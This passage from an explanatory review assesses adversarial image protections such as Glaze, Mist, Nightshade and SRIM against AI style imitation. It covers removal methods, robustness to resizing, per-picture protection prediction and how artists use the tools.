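LightShed did poorly on Mist in a later test. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used textual inversion to learn cats from protected pictures that they had cleaned in various ways. In more than 85 percent of pairs, volunteers preferred the cats learned from unprotected pictures to those learned from pictures cleaned by LightShed.

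However, the volunteers didn't rate cats learned from Mist-protected pictures significantly worse than those learned from unprotected ones, even with the protection intact. The study had 15 participants and about 20 pairs for each method, so it may have been too small to detect Mist's effect. Without a significant effect to compare against, it's hard to tell how well the protection was removed.

Pleimling and colleagues found that imitators don't need specialized tools to remove image protection, because general-purpose image editors such as the open model FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o can remove it. In one test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. A classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 1.3 percent of the resulting imitations, compared with 48 percent after a specialized removal method and 75 percent after FLUX. Even after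 FLUX, it ranked Van Gogh first for only 4 percent. Without a figure for unprotected paintings, we can't tell whether remaining protection or the classifier explains that low share.

In more than 80 percent of pairs, volunteers rated cats generated after training on GPT-4o's output as better matches for the description than cats generated after training on unprotected pictures. Because its output gave better results than the originals, GPT-4o had probably redrawn part of the pictures. That may not matter for a picture of a cat, but it could remove some of the style that an imitator wants to copy.

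### Surviving a change of size

Protection can also fail when nobody is trying to remove it. Phone photographs often have 10 megapixels or more, and image editors shrink them to about 0.25–4 megapixels before encoding. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, studied how this shrinking affects a perturbation.

Shrinking each side of an image by a factor of $s$ makes each new pixel roughly the average of $s^2$ old ones. If the changes to those old pixels are independent, they partly cancel, leaving about $1/s$ of their typical size and $1/s^2$ of their energy. For a photograph reduced from 12 megapixels to 1, $s$ is about 3.5, so a perturbation of 8/255 would shrink to about 2.3/255. In a test on 2-megapixel photographs, a perturbation computed at full size changed the edits by an LPIPS distance of 0.157 without resizing, 0.077 at half the width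 and 0.044 at a third of the width.

Coarser patterns survive shrinking better, but each works well only over a limited range of sizes. One protection computed at 1 megapixel changed edits by 0.189 when the photograph shrank to half its width and by 0.077 when it shrank to an eighth. The usual remedy is to compute the perturbation under many random transformations $T$ and maximize the average loss:

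$$\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_T\,L\big(T(x+\delta)\big)$$

A high average can hide sizes at which the protection is weak. Guo and colleagues therefore maximize the effect at the weakest size:

$$\max_\delta\;\min_s\;\frac{\|\mathcal{E}(R_s(x+\delta))-\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\|}{\|\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\|}$$

Here $R_s$ shrinks the image and $\mathcal{E}$ is the editor's encoder. Checking every size at every iteration would take too long, so their method, SRIM, checks one size at a time and favors those where the protection has been weakest.

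On editors from the FLUX.2 family, SRIM's weakest result was 2.3 to 2.4 times as strong as the weakest result of the best earlier protection computed with random transformations. Targeting the size at which protection is weakest probably accounts for less than half of this gain. In one worked example that used the same loss throughout, the smallest relative change to the latent code was 0.44 for a perturbation computed at a single size, 1.37 for one computed by averaging over sizes and 1.54 for SRIM.

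To compute the perturbation, the owner needs the encoder of the editor's model family but doesn't need to know how the editor resizes photographs. Resizing may matter less for artists than for people sharing phone photographs, because a smaller picture shrinks less before it reaches the encoder. In the Glaze survey, more than 80 percent of artists said they already used watermarks or lower resolution for the work they posted.

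### Protections designed to survive removal

Other researchers have designed perturbations to survive deliberate processing. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that its protection withstands noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and super-resolution. Park and colleagues claim only that their protective model resists light purification.

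In their worst-case test of BlurGuard, Kim and colleagues assumed that an imitator could choose among existing removal methods, but they did not consider a method designed specifically to remove BlurGuard's protection.

Yang and colleagues also compared AntiPure, their purification-resistant attack, with two other protections. After purification, the generated faces' similarity to the real person was 0.55 with AntiPure, 0.59 with a newer method called CAAT and 0.61 with PhotoGuard, so the improvement over CAAT is small. AntiPure's protection survived rotation, and cropping and enlarging the photographs made it stronger.

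Protection can fail even when it is designed against a known removal method. Pleimling and colleagues started with 17 face pictures from which they had already removed the protection added by UnGANable, a tool that disrupts editing by GANs. They recomputed the perturbations with their own purifier included in each iteration. The new protection survived the same purifier in only 17 percent of the pictures, or about three. The loss stopped improving after four iterations, so a better search might protect more pictures.

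A fair test would also let the imitator respond to the improved protection. SRIM remained the strongest of the methods Guo and colleagues compared after purifying the images, but it may not have stopped the edits. LightShed is closer to an opponent who knows the method, because it learns from examples of the protection it is meant to remove. Anyone could train a similar tool on pictures protected with AntiPure or SRIM once the code is public.

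### Predicting how well a picture will be protected

An artist who uses Glaze has no easy way to check whether it worked on a particular picture. Average results give little guidance, because Hönig and colleagues found that the effectiveness of protection differed greatly between artists, and Ye and colleagues found that it differed greatly between people in photographs.

In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured these differences on 300 artworks, using six protection methods at nine strengths. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one artwork at a time and scored the protection from 0 to 1. A score of 0 meant the model imitated the artwork as well as it would have without protection, and 1 meant it did no better than before fine-tuning. Scores differed more between artworks than between repeated runs on the same artwork. Artworks that were hard to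 protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others.

How hard a picture is to protect depends largely on the picture itself, so a program called PATINA can estimate the difficulty in advance. It uses the artwork, the progress of the protection program and the response of an existing diffusion model to the protected picture. This takes about an eighth as much computing as fine-tuning a model to check the protection. To set the acceptable level of protection, five raters each picked the score at which about half of the imitations no longer showed the artist's style or were too distorted to use, and the median of their choices became the threshold.

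By one measure of style, 12.8 percent of the artworks that PATINA predicted would reach this level fell short. The error rate was 19.2 percent for artists who relied on the protection method's average and 9.5 percent for those who fine-tuned a model as a trial.

PATINA can also set the protection method and strength separately for each picture. With the same limit on the average visibility of the perturbations, 17.8 percent of artworks fell short when every picture got the same treatment, compared with 3.8 percent when PATINA set the treatment for each one. For the hardest quarter of artworks, the share dropped from 48 to 3 percent.

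Those gains depend on the imitator not cleaning the pictures first. When Kang and colleagues applied strong purification, few artworks reached the required level with any method. Artists can then use PATINA mainly to identify which pictures they can't protect and decide whether to post them.

### Use by artists and effects on commercial models

The re-tests show that a determined imitator can remove these protections, but not how many would try. Glaze could still help an artist whose imitators only download pictures and run a standard program, although the result Hönig and colleagues got without processing the images suggests it would help less than its developers' tests imply.

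Glaze and Nightshade had more than 8.8 million downloads by June 2025, according to *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025), a press release from the Technical University of Darmstadt, where several of LightShed's developers work. The release describes the tools as particularly popular with digital artists who want to prevent imitation of their style. The number of users is probably much lower than the number of downloads, because people may download a program again for each new version or on another computer. Downloads also don't show how many protected pictures are online.

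In the Glaze survey, 88 percent of artists said they would like to use the tool. The share may be lower among artists in general, because some participants came through the Concept Art Association, which had raised more than $200,000 to fight AI art.

With Nightshade, Shan and colleagues aim to give developers a reason to respect opt-outs and requests not to scrape a website's pictures, which is a broader goal than protecting one artist's style. Filtering out poisoned images would require checking millions or billions of pictures, making scraping more expensive. The researchers also argue that a working filter would benefit artists, since a developer who discards every protected picture is doing what the artists asked.

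LightShed weakens this argument because it can clean the pictures as well as detect them. A developer who cleans the pictures and trains on them pays only for the extra computing. Shan and colleagues also report that they have talked with several companies in the creative industries that want to use Nightshade on their copyrighted work.

The best evidence that Glaze works against a commercial service comes from its developers, who tested it on scenario.gg, a website that trains a model on pictures a user uploads. They didn't know which model or training method the site used. For pictures by four working artists, the artists who judged the results rated the protection as successful in 92.5 percent of cases. Only 6.2 percent of the imitations based on unprotected pictures failed. This test is more realistic than one on the developers' own computers, but they supplied all the training pictures.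 They also ran it in 2023 or earlier, before Hönig and colleagues published their results.

Neither the developers' tests nor the later re-tests document a commercial generator that got worse because it trained on scraped pictures protected with Glaze or Nightshade. Outsiders would find such an effect hard to detect, because a company that filters out protected pictures could release a model as good as one from a company that never collected any. Companies' records of which pictures they discarded and why would be much better evidence of whether Nightshade deters scraping.
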